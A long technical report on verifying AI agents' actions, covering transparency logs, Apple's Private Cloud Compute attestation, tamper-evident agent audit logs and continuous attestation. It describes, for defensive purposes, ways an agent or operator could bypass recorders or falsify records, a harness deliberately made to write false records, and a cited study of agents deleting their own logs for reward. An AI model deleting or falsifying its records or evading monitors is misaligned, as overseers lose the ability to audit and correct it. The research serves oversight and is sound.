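A one-bit error ended Yeti 2022, another log run by DigiCert, with no attacker involved. On 30 June 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter calculated a root hash from the first 65,569,149 entries and found that it didn't match the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer traced the error to a single entry. He flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until he found a version that fitted the tree. The bit had changed before DigiCert signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

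DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have had to find different data that produced the damaged hash, which is practically impossible with SHA-256. It also couldn't publish a corrected root, because it had already signed the wrong one for that number of entries. Chrome retired the log on 21 July 2021, as announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021). Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users.

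The failure of the Yeti 2022 log is evidence that readers can detect even the smallest change to a very large log. It also means that an accidental fault can make a record nobody tampered with look altered. If an agent's operator used only one log, such a fault could leave the operator unable to prove the agent's past behaviour. Sending each entry to two logs on separate hardware would reduce that risk.

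Logs have also published entries late and lost data. In January 2022, DigiCert's oldest log published 1,780 entries dated a week earlier (Ayer, *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, 2022). During that week, nobody could find the certificates in the log, even though they had valid receipts. Chrome retired two more of DigiCert's logs in October 2022 after database failures that the company couldn't repair (DeBlasio, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, 2022).

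### Certificates that nobody noticed

The most instructive failure for an agent's audit record involved logs that worked properly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's authorisation. That is the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address.

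Fina itself had submitted the certificates to public logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each certificate but not when each one entered a log, so it is unclear how long the evidence had been public. Cloudflare responded only in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, noted on 3 September that three of the certificates were still valid, and Fina revoked them the next day.

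Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the problem, since it runs both logs and a monitoring service that warns its customers about false certificates. But its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so the company hadn't switched alerts on for all its own domains. When outsiders reported the problem privately, Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports.

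Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. The possible harm was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's software did. Fina said it had destroyed the matching private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

Detection also depended on luck. Most programs that look up addresses don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. Chrome has since required the authorities it trusts to start logging every certificate by 15 June 2026, and DigiCert now logs even its test certificates (DigiCert, 2026). But Chrome's rule doesn't apply to authorities outside its programme, as Fina was.

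Downloading a log can be difficult too. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan reported that his monitor could fetch about 70 entries a second from one DigiCert log when it needed about 120 to keep up. Its backlog had reached about 100 million entries and, at those rates, would grow by more than four million a day. A company could cause the same problem by publishing its agents' records but limiting how fast anyone may read them.

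Monitors have been good at detecting changes to these logs, even of a single bit, but people have been much less reliable about reading the entries. The Merkle tree also could not have forced Fina to log anything, or exposed a split view unless readers compared the versions of the log they had received.

### Who could refuse an unlogged action

Browsers can impose a logging rule because they check every certificate when someone tries to use it. A website needs a certificate that its visitors' browsers will accept, and a few companies make most of those browsers. Chrome rejects certificates without enough log receipts, which gave certificate authorities a strong commercial reason to log even before Chrome's programme required it.

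The best equivalent for an agent's actions is whoever receives the action and can refuse it. A bank could reject any payment order that didn't come with proof of inclusion in two logs run by companies independent of the agent's operator. The operator could then keep a payment out of the logs only by not using that bank. Receipts alone would be a poor choice because a bank can't always reverse a payment, whereas a website's owner can have a false certificate revoked. The bank should wait for an inclusion proof and a tree head that enough witnesses have signed.

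If all the agent's banks applied the same rule to the same logs, an auditor could count its payments across all of them, which no single bank can do. Each log entry would need an identifier for the agent that the operator couldn't change by registering it again under a new name. The auditor could detect that the agent had exceeded its limit but couldn't prevent it. An attested counter that approves each payment could prevent it, and outsiders could use the logs to check the counter.

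Many of an agent's other actions, such as reading a customer's file or running a command on its own server, have no outside recipient who could refuse them if they weren't logged. The operator could route every action through a component that writes the log first, as L3M does, and use attestation to show that this component is running. The log's completeness would then depend on that component.

Someone would also need to recognise a bad entry. A website's owner can do this because it knows which certificates it ordered, but an agent may take thousands of small actions that no person planned. Unlike certificates, which are public, an agent's records may contain private data. Its operator could publish only hashes of the entries, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the content. An auditor would then need the original records from the operator, and if the operator had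 lost them, the auditor could confirm only that the entries had existed.

Software releases suit a public log better than actions do, because releases are fewer and publishers can usually let outsiders inspect them. A user's device can also refuse to connect to a server running a version that isn't in the log. WhatsApp's app already rejects releases that Cloudflare hasn't logged, and Apple's devices apply a similar rule to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests on its own servers.

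## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where only published software may run

A verifier compares a measurement with a reference value, which somebody has to supply. Keylime's users write their own list of approved files, and WhatsApp's app accepts any release that Cloudflare has signed. Apple records the measurement of every production release of Private Cloud Compute in a public append-only log, and an iPhone or Mac encrypts its request only to servers that attest to a release in that log.

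Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. It runs the Apple Intelligence features that need a larger model than the device can hold, often without the user knowing. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofreads text locally but sends it to Apple's servers to summarise it.

### A request, step by step

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the device decides which servers may read a request, and Dittmar and colleagues describe the tokens that control access:

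1. The device shows an identity service that it may use Private Cloud Compute and receives a long-lived token. It uses this token to obtain a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the tokens without seeing their contents, so it can't link them to the user later.
2. The device asks for servers, and a load balancer offers a few that are probably free. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person towards a compromised server.
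3. The device checks each server's certificate and attested measurement, and rules out any server whose release isn't in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each server that passed.
5. The request travels through another company's relay, as WhatsApp's requests do. A gateway checks the one-time token. One of the chosen servers then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

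The encryption enforces the rule about listed software, because a server running anything else has no key to decrypt the request. A bank could protect a payment credential the same way, by encrypting it only to servers that attest to running a listed version of an agent's protected layer.

### Code that stays the same after start-up

The server may have taken its measurement hours before a request arrives, so Apple removed the usual ways of changing software after start-up. A server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for that machine. The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The same mechanism stops the server from compiling new code at run time.

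Apple also left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine, and the tools for debugging a live system. Only log records whose format Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the server. The Secure Enclave changes the data volume's encryption keys at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

A self-modifying agent does what these bans prevent. A Private Cloud Compute server would block the new executors that Exo's guardian builds during a task. The scheme works partly because its software can't change itself. Because prompts aren't code, an agent that edited only its prompts might still run under such a ban.

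Apple does run agents on the service. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, dates a large revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026 and reproduces the new contents list. The list includes an agent that coordinates tools across several servers, another that keeps a limited memory between requests, and a chapter on settings and assets that can change while a server runs. These agents can choose different tools for each task, which gives them some flexibility without new code. Exo's savings, however, came from tools written after the task began.

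### What outside researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced a research environment that runs these images in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can check the log's consistency, start a release, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software. The virtual machine runs the same programs as a real server, although Apple had to adapt the kernel and the start-up process.

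In 2024, Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that ran code with any permissions the attacker chose, and up to $100,000 for running unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

Apple publishes only selected parts of the source code, under a restrictive licence. These include the code that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters logs. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce the builds, and that the published programs lack the internal names that would make them easier to read. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open alternative, also concludes that a third party can't rebuild a release, though it can confirm which one is running.

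### Flaws made public in 2026

One serious flaw was in a program that installs software while a server starts. The program ran with full administrative rights before most of the server's protections were active, and it didn't properly check where it was writing files. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security firm Sentry, reports that one of the firm's researchers used the flaw to redirect a server's operating data, including data about AI requests, to an outside machine. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the attacker needed a privileged position on the network. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid the researcher $150,000.

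The flawed program was part of Apple's published software, so logging a release didn't make it safe. But publication helped an outsider find the flaw, because the researcher worked in Apple's research environment. The flaw resembles the unmeasured settings file in WhatsApp's system, since in both cases data that arrived during start-up could change what an approved server did.

Dittmar and colleagues found smaller discrepancies by testing the live service. Its servers accepted long-lived tokens with invalid signatures, even though the published code includes a signature check. The researchers concluded that Apple had apparently not switched the check on. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token, so this didn't give strangers access. But even someone who read the source code carefully could be wrong about what the servers enforce.

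The one-time tokens also worked two to five times before the service refused them. This probably matters little for summarising emails, but the same fault would make a payment limit ineffective. A bank that issued an agent 100 single-use tokens a day might accept several hundred payments.

### From Apple's chips to Google's data centres

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers that Apple had designed around its own chips. *OpenPcc* criticises this because the company that runs the service also vouches for the hardware. Apple photographs the servers' components in high resolution during manufacture, and an independent observer monitors the inspection when the servers reach the data centre. Apple also commissioned an outside audit of its controls over the system that sets up the servers, but a user who distrusts Apple still has no second chip maker to rely on.

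Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, announced that the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and agents that use tools, would run on Google Cloud. The machines there combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software beneath the virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple also continues to use its own servers. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to update its security guide for the new system later in the year.

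The expansion adds the hardware that TEE.fail broke, but Apple has prepared for that kind of attack. It requires hardware from at least two independent makers to attest the software of any component that could leak users' data. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would presumably also have to defeat another maker's chip. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which serves much the same purpose as a Proof of Cloud.

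Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust. If an AI company had the same arrangement, a regulator suspicious of the company could rely on several chip makers to identify the software, but the company would still choose its own reference values.

### Two listed releases that behave differently

Being in the log also says nothing about what a release does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a model of a newer Apple feature, which uses Private Cloud Compute to certify that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. If B is a server's program, m(B) its measurement and L the set of logged measurements, the device's rule is

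accept B if the attestation of m(B) is valid and m(B) ∈ L

The researchers built two servers of their own rather than using Apple's, and recorded both servers' programs in the log. The servers returned identical files for all 27 test photographs, and the client accepted both. One server also secretly saved about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel copy almost perfectly. The saved data looked like a by-product of training a model. In the researchers' small network, it amounted to the picture multiplied by a single number, which was also saved, so dividing by that number recovered the picture. The client rejected this server after the researchers removed its measurement from the log.

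The researchers had approved the dishonest program themselves, so the outcome was nearly guaranteed, and it isn't evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. An expert could have found the extra code by comparing the two programs, but a phone can't make that comparison, and neither could a bank that received only the hash of an agent's latest version.

### Three ways to admit an update

The most direct way to adapt Apple's scheme to an agent is to log each version before it runs. The protected layer would hash the agent's new harness, submit the hash and the code to a log, and start the new version only after receiving proof that the log included it. The bank could then refuse to deal with any unlisted version. The log would give investigators a complete list of what was allowed to run, but a harmful edit could still run once it was logged.

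Alternatively, the verifier can accept any version that an approved reviewer has signed, storing the reviewer's public key instead of a growing list of hashes. Old signatures stay valid, so the verifier also needs a list of withdrawn versions or a minimum version number. Secure Boot has had this problem with old bootloaders. Anyone who stole the reviewer's key could approve any version, but if the verifier also required signed versions to be in a public log, such approvals would at least be visible.

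The remaining option is to attest a fixed layer that controls which changes the machine accepts. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) assumes that malware controls all the device's ordinary software. The verifier sends an update and a random challenge. A small piece of trusted code, protected by hardware, then uses a secret key to compute a hash of the updated memory. A correct hash proves that the update is in place.

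PURE can also prove that the device has erased its memory and restarted. Together, these proofs establish that the old software is gone and the new software started from a clean state, which Keylime's list of files can't show. The design needed only about 0.4% more hardware, and producing the combined proofs took a few hundred milliseconds.

PURE lets a verifier repair a compromised device, whereas *CASU* (2022), by De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, is meant to prevent the compromise. Its hardware blocks every change to the program's memory except an authenticated update, and stops the processor from running code stored as data. Since nothing else can alter the program, one successful attestation after an update is enough until the next update. Apple applies the same reasoning to its servers on a much larger scale.

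Both designs check that an update came from an authorised party and rely on that party to judge whether the update is a good idea. CASU also doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing approved code already on the device, and neither design covers physical tampering.

Unlike these devices, a self-modifying agent writes the updates it requests, so the fixed layer can't treat it as an authorised source. The layer needs either an outside signature on each edit or a rule it can apply by itself, such as rejecting any edit that changes the payment counter. Exo's default guardian checks only that the code builds, so it would need a much stricter rule before a bank could rely on it.

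### Yearly versions and hourly versions

A log could easily keep up with an agent that released a new version every hour. That makes 8,760 versions a year, and an inclusion proof for a log of that size needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Reviewing the versions is the hard part. Suppose an expert needs 16 hours to review one version and works 2,000 hours a year:

| New versions | Number per year | Hours of review per year | Full-time reviewers |
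|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 16 | 0.01 |
| Once a week, like Meta's base image | 52 | 832 | 0.4 |
| As often as Hope commits changes | About 2,460 | About 39,400 | 20 |
| Once an hour | 8,760 | 140,160 | 70 |

Sixteen hours is a guess, and many edits are small enough to check much faster. But two working days isn't excessive, given that Trail of Bits needed 12 weeks of consultants' time to examine WhatsApp's system once. If agents edited themselves differently, each would also need its own reviewers.

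Review delay is a problem even with unlimited staff. If an agent modified itself every hour and each review took 16 hours, about 16 versions would always be awaiting approval. Apple's 90-day limit for publishing software images would be too long at this pace, because the agent could go through 2,160 versions before outsiders saw the first.

It is also unclear who would review the agent's versions. Apple's engineers approve its releases, and outside researchers look for mistakes out of curiosity or for a reward, but nobody outside Apple has to read any particular release. That works tolerably for software that handles requests from a huge number of people. Few researchers would volunteer to study a version that one company's agent used for an hour. The operator's staff would know the code best, but a bank that doubts the operator would want to choose its own reviewers, and someone would have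 to pay them.

Language models could review an edit in minutes, as Hope's panel already does. The verifier would then rely on the reviewing model and its instructions, so it would need reference values for those too. A sensible division would have people study the protected layer and its rules for accepting edits, perhaps a few times a year, and models check the hourly edits. If the protected layer held the payment credential and the counter, a bad edit that got past the models might make the agent waste money or fail at its task, but it couldn't raise the payment limit.

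## Agent Flight Recorder and other tamper-evident records of agents' actions

A public log like Apple's could list every version of an agent that its operator permits to run, but not what each version did. For that, an outsider needs the agent's audit record. Several research systems published in 2026 protect such records with cryptography. They are good at revealing changes to old entries, but they do much less to establish that the entries were true when written or that none is missing.

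### Unaltered, true and complete

Suppose an agent's record lists 90 payments for yesterday. A bank might ask whether anyone has altered the entries since the agent made them, whether the 90 payments happened as described, and whether there was a 91st. Each question needs separate evidence, because an unaltered entry may have been false from the start, and a record of 90 true entries may omit a payment that broke a limit.

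*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from financial auditing and applies it to an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signature on the agent's log can't show which of these happened.

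The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the requirement doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### Hash chains and forward security

Most tamper-evident records start with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

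hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i. A TPM extends its registers by the same rule. With the two-digit hash from the earlier examples, a log of three payments looks like this:

| Payment | Original log | Second payment changed to 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | H(00 ‖ 20) = 43 | H(00 ‖ 20) = 43 |
| 35 | H(43 ‖ 35) = 81 | H(43 ‖ 36) = 88 |
| 50 | H(81 ‖ 50) = 14 | H(88 ‖ 50) = 64 |

Anyone who saved the final value, 14, can detect the change. But if someone deletes the last payment, the shorter chain ends at 81 and every remaining link is correct. Someone who controls the whole log can also change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. So a chain protects a record only if somebody else holds one of its recent values.

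In the late 1990s, two pairs of cryptographers, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, and Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, worked on logs that could survive a break-in. In this kind of scheme, called forward-secure logging, the machine starts with a secret key and a trusted party keeps a copy. The machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

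kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. To forge a code for an earlier entry, the intruder would have to reverse the hash. The trusted party can recompute every key from the first one, so it would notice a change to any of the 500 entries, but it wouldn't notice false entries the intruder adds afterwards. If the trusted party is the agent's operator, the scheme protects the operator from intruders but doesn't protect a bank from the operator.

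### What Agent Flight Recorder stores

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a record for disputes in which the other side doesn't trust the agent's operator. A recorder on the agent's machine intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that checked the action, and their verdicts |
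| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what request they saw |
| Execution | The exact command or request that ran |
| Effects | The result, change or error |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results that the agent used |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and skills |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority |

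The code hashes are especially useful for a self-modifying agent because they link each action to the version of the harness that took it. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches, typically of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. If Mₜ is the root hash of batch t, the recorder publishes

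Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Each published value depends on the one before, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. The values go on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. The entries' contents stay encrypted off the blockchain. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries without revealing thousands of others.

A transparency log could serve the same purpose more cheaply if the bank and the operator had agreed on one beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for parties that haven't agreed on anyone neutral. With either option, someone has to store the contents of the records.

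In the threat model, an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different people different histories (a split view). The design does not guarantee that entries written after the takeover are true. Entries written before it are safe once their batch is on the blockchain. With one action per second and batches of 100, about 100 seconds of recent history remain exposed.

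### Tests of the recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions for each kind of attack. The table gives the share of attempts that the verifier detected:

| Protection | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Split views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
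| All of these and the blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The only changes the hash chain missed were to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them, and there were no false alarms. As with the tampering tests of Proof-of-Guardrail, the cryptography made most of these results predictable, so they mainly confirm that the program works as designed. Detecting that someone has cut off the end of a log after a takeover still requires a copy stored elsewhere.

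Writing an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. The added time is about 27 microseconds, which is trivial beside almost any tool call, although the paper presents the full 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes as the overhead. At the fees the paper assumes, publishing 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

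The fixed fields also make investigations easier. In one staged incident, a text search of an ordinary log for a guardrail's verdict returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the policy field returned only that entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the design does not aim for completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the recorder drops an event before its batch is complete, the log still passes every check.

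### A kernel that records what agents report

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on computers those people own. Zhang's system, PunkGo, has a trusted component called a kernel, which is an ordinary program rather than part of the operating system. An agent submits each action to the kernel, which checks the agent's permissions and budget, adds an entry to a Merkle-tree log and returns a receipt. The kernel can also hold an action until a person approves it.

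The budget works as a rate limit. In one test, an agent with a budget of 100 made six changes that used 15 each, and the kernel refused the seventh because only 10 remained. In another, Zhang altered an entry directly in the database, and the proof for that entry then failed. The kernel handles about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for a personal agent.

The main weakness is that the agent, not the kernel, carries out the actions. After running a command, the agent reports the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks that the hashes have the right format but not that they match any real data. Zhang acknowledges that the log contains what agents claim to have done. It also omits any action an agent doesn't report.

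PunkGo's completeness guarantee therefore covers only actions that an agent submits and that have both permission and enough budget. When Zhang submitted 15 permitted actions and five forbidden ones, the log gained 15 entries, so an auditor couldn't have learned that the agent had tried to exceed its permissions. The kernel also omits actions that it refuses for lack of budget. Since a command has already run by the time the agent reports it, the log could be missing commands that ran. An administrator could also rebuild the entire log, and Zhang leaves a defence against this, such as running the kernel in an enclave, to future work.

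### When a decision counts as recorded

A log can also lose entries when no one has tampered with it. Computers often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so if a machine crashes just after an agent gets permission to make a payment, the log entry can be lost even though the payment goes ahead.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a service that decides whether to permit each request and signs a receipt for the decision. The receipt states whether the entry had reached the disk when the service answered. This makes the cost of waiting easy to measure:

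| When the service answers | Decisions per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the entry is safely on disk | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| After the entry is safely on disk | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

These figures are for four simultaneous workers. Extra workers didn't raise the slower rate, because the service writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. As with an attested payment counter, the delay matters less for payments than for thousands of small tool calls.

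A client that keeps its receipt can later demand the matching entry, which gives some protection against deletion. But Beshane excludes both requests that bypass the service and rollbacks to an older, internally valid log.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether such a service loses entries when something breaks. The service, Oathpost, adds each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering, and refuses to answer if it can't. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes and full storage, and compared the clients' own records of 155,946 requests with the log. The log contained every decision that a client had received.

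Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received. The hash chain still verified every time, for the same reason the three-payment chain did after losing its last entry.

The main tests also produced the opposite error, with the log containing 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. Shaw concludes that the chain records decisions rather than actions, so an entry permitting a payment doesn't prove that the agent made it. By default, Oathpost's client software also lets a call run when the service is unavailable and leaves only a local note. A bank would want the stricter setting, which blocks the call.

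| System | Who writes the entry | Can an action bypass the writer? | What the tests or design support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | Yes, by a route that it doesn't intercept | Published entries are unaltered |
| PunkGo | The kernel, from the agent's own report | Yes, because the agent acts outside the kernel | Entries are unaltered, unless an administrator rebuilds the log |
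| Beshane's receipts | The service that makes the decision | Yes, if a request never reaches the service | Entries with a retained receipt are unaltered and survive a crash |
| Oathpost | The service that makes the decision | Yes; Shaw assumes that every call reaches it | No decision given to a client went missing in the faults tested |

None of the four establishes that its entries accurately describe what happened outside the system, or that the agent took no other actions.

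### How a valid chain can preserve a false account

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness's record and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 records, because it protects whatever text it receives and the text was already false when it reached the chain.

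Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but its record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made, for this and one similar reason.

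Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. One model examiner detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%, and a human panel detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

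Zhao proves that stronger signatures can't close this gap. Suppose that in one case an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any method that relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict in both cases. The claim that every email had approval is true in the first case and false in the second, so the only sound verdict is that the log can't settle whether the claim is true. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email in an independent record and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

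### Recording where every action must pass

One remedy is to put the log writer at a point every action must pass through, as L3M does inside its harness. For a self-modifying agent, the log writer has to be inside the protected layer, along with the payment credential.

Dai and colleagues recorded agents' actions from outside the harness. One recorder logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and another logged every process start and file change. In the final set of 84 runs, the only way out of the agent's network was through the traffic recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded. This would suit an agent that rewrites its harness, because neither recorder depends on the harness's code.

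An outsider still needs evidence that the operator is running the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attesting the gateway that handles tool calls, though they haven't built this. The verifier could then compare the gateway's measurement with a published build instead of trusting the operator to leave recording on. It would also need evidence, such as the network settings, that the agent cannot bypass the gateway. A stolen attestation key would defeat the check.

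Even then, the record would cover only what the agent did. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that an enclave runs whatever code it receives and an audit trail records whatever the agent does. If a malicious document causes an agent to pay the wrong person, the log can be complete, unaltered and accurate even though the payment was wrong.

### Comparing records that different parties keep

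Another remedy is to check the agent's record against one that somebody else wrote. Dai and colleagues compared the harness's record with their outside ledger, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as inventions or changes. They fixed the rules before the final 84 runs, and the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 genuine records. The rules depend on the format of the harness's record, so if an agent changed its own log format, the comparison would need a new rule to work again.

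The operator could rewrite a ledger that it runs itself, so the researchers also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. An AI company that runs its agents on its own models would have no independent copy to offer a regulator.

The bank's statement is the natural second record of a payment. An auditor could match the agent's log against statements from every bank it is known to use, although a payment through an unknown bank would appear in neither. Zhao recommends naming a second recorder for each kind of consequential action. This is harder for actions on the agent's own machine, where the operator may have to run both recorders.

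If every available log is incomplete, the overlap between them can indicate how much they all missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log caught 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all actions, the total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the logs list 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

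Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this on replayed agent sessions in which the logging software really failed. The 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. If another 23 runs with data problems are counted as failures, the rate falls to about 90%, too low to show that the method met its target. The estimate also needed a record of the final state of the agent's environment. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true total in ten runs.

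The method can fail without warning if the logs tend to miss the same actions. It is therefore better suited to accidental gaps than to gaps created by an agent or operator with a reason to hide particular payments. Deliberate hiding is a realistic concern, since Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted parts of their own records unprompted when doing so raised their reward.

If one trusted counter numbers every action, auditors can detect missing records without estimating. The attested counter that limits an agent's payments could also number each approval. A jump from payment 57 to payment 59 in the log would then show that a record was missing, and an auditor could compare the last entry with the counter's latest number to check that none were missing from the end.

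## MITRE's draft framework for repeating the check while a system runs

A counter that numbers an agent's approvals is reliable only while the software running it still matches what the machine measured. In their draft *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) set out how to keep checking software while it runs. They complain that operators usually check a program only when it starts and assume that nothing changes afterwards, although the program may later load unauthorised code or run on a kernel that an attacker has altered.

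MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wrote the draft with Fr0ntierX and Invary. Fr0ntierX sells a platform for running programs in enclaves, and Invary sells software that checks a running kernel. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises that software as implementing part of the framework, and MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) names the software as an example of a defence. The draft endorses no product, but both companies would gain if customers came to expect continuous checks.

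*Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is a draft dated May 2026. MITRE (2026) released it on 16 July and invited comments until the end of August. The working group has not yet built an open-source version or tested the proposed defences on it.

### Three layers of evidence

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | When the machine collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine enclave with acceptable firmware? | The hardware's attestation report, firmware versions | Mainly at start-up |
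| Software images | Is the loaded software the approved software? | Hashes and signatures of program images, the IMA log | At start-up and when the operator deploys programs |
| Running state | Has anything changed since, and does the software behave as expected? | Kernel tables, newly started programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with reference values and passes or fails each layer. For the running state it can also give an alert, which lets an operator record unusual behaviour without shutting anything down. If any layer fails, the whole machine fails. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing encryption keys only to a machine that passes and revoking them when it fails. They also advise replacing a failed machine with a fresh copy instead of repairing it.

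The running-state checks cover some of what IMA misses, such as changes to the kernel's tables in memory. The image layer is harder to use with a self-modifying agent because an undeclared program counts as a failure, so an agent that compiled a new tool could lose its keys.

In its image layer, the draft splits the reference values between two parties. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and the monitoring tools, and the customer who deploys the software can't override them. This is meant to stop an insider from approving a tampered kernel. The same split would suit these agents well, because the publisher of an agent's protected layer could fix that layer's hash and the operator could then approve changes only to the editable harness.

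### How old the evidence can be

If reports stop arriving, the draft recommends withdrawing trust after twice the reporting interval. Suppose reports are due every minute and the last good one describes the machine at noon. If the 12:01 report doesn't arrive, trust lapses at 12:02. Until then, the bank is relying on evidence up to two minutes old. In two minutes, an agent making one payment a second could make 120 payments, more than the daily limit of 100 in the earlier example.

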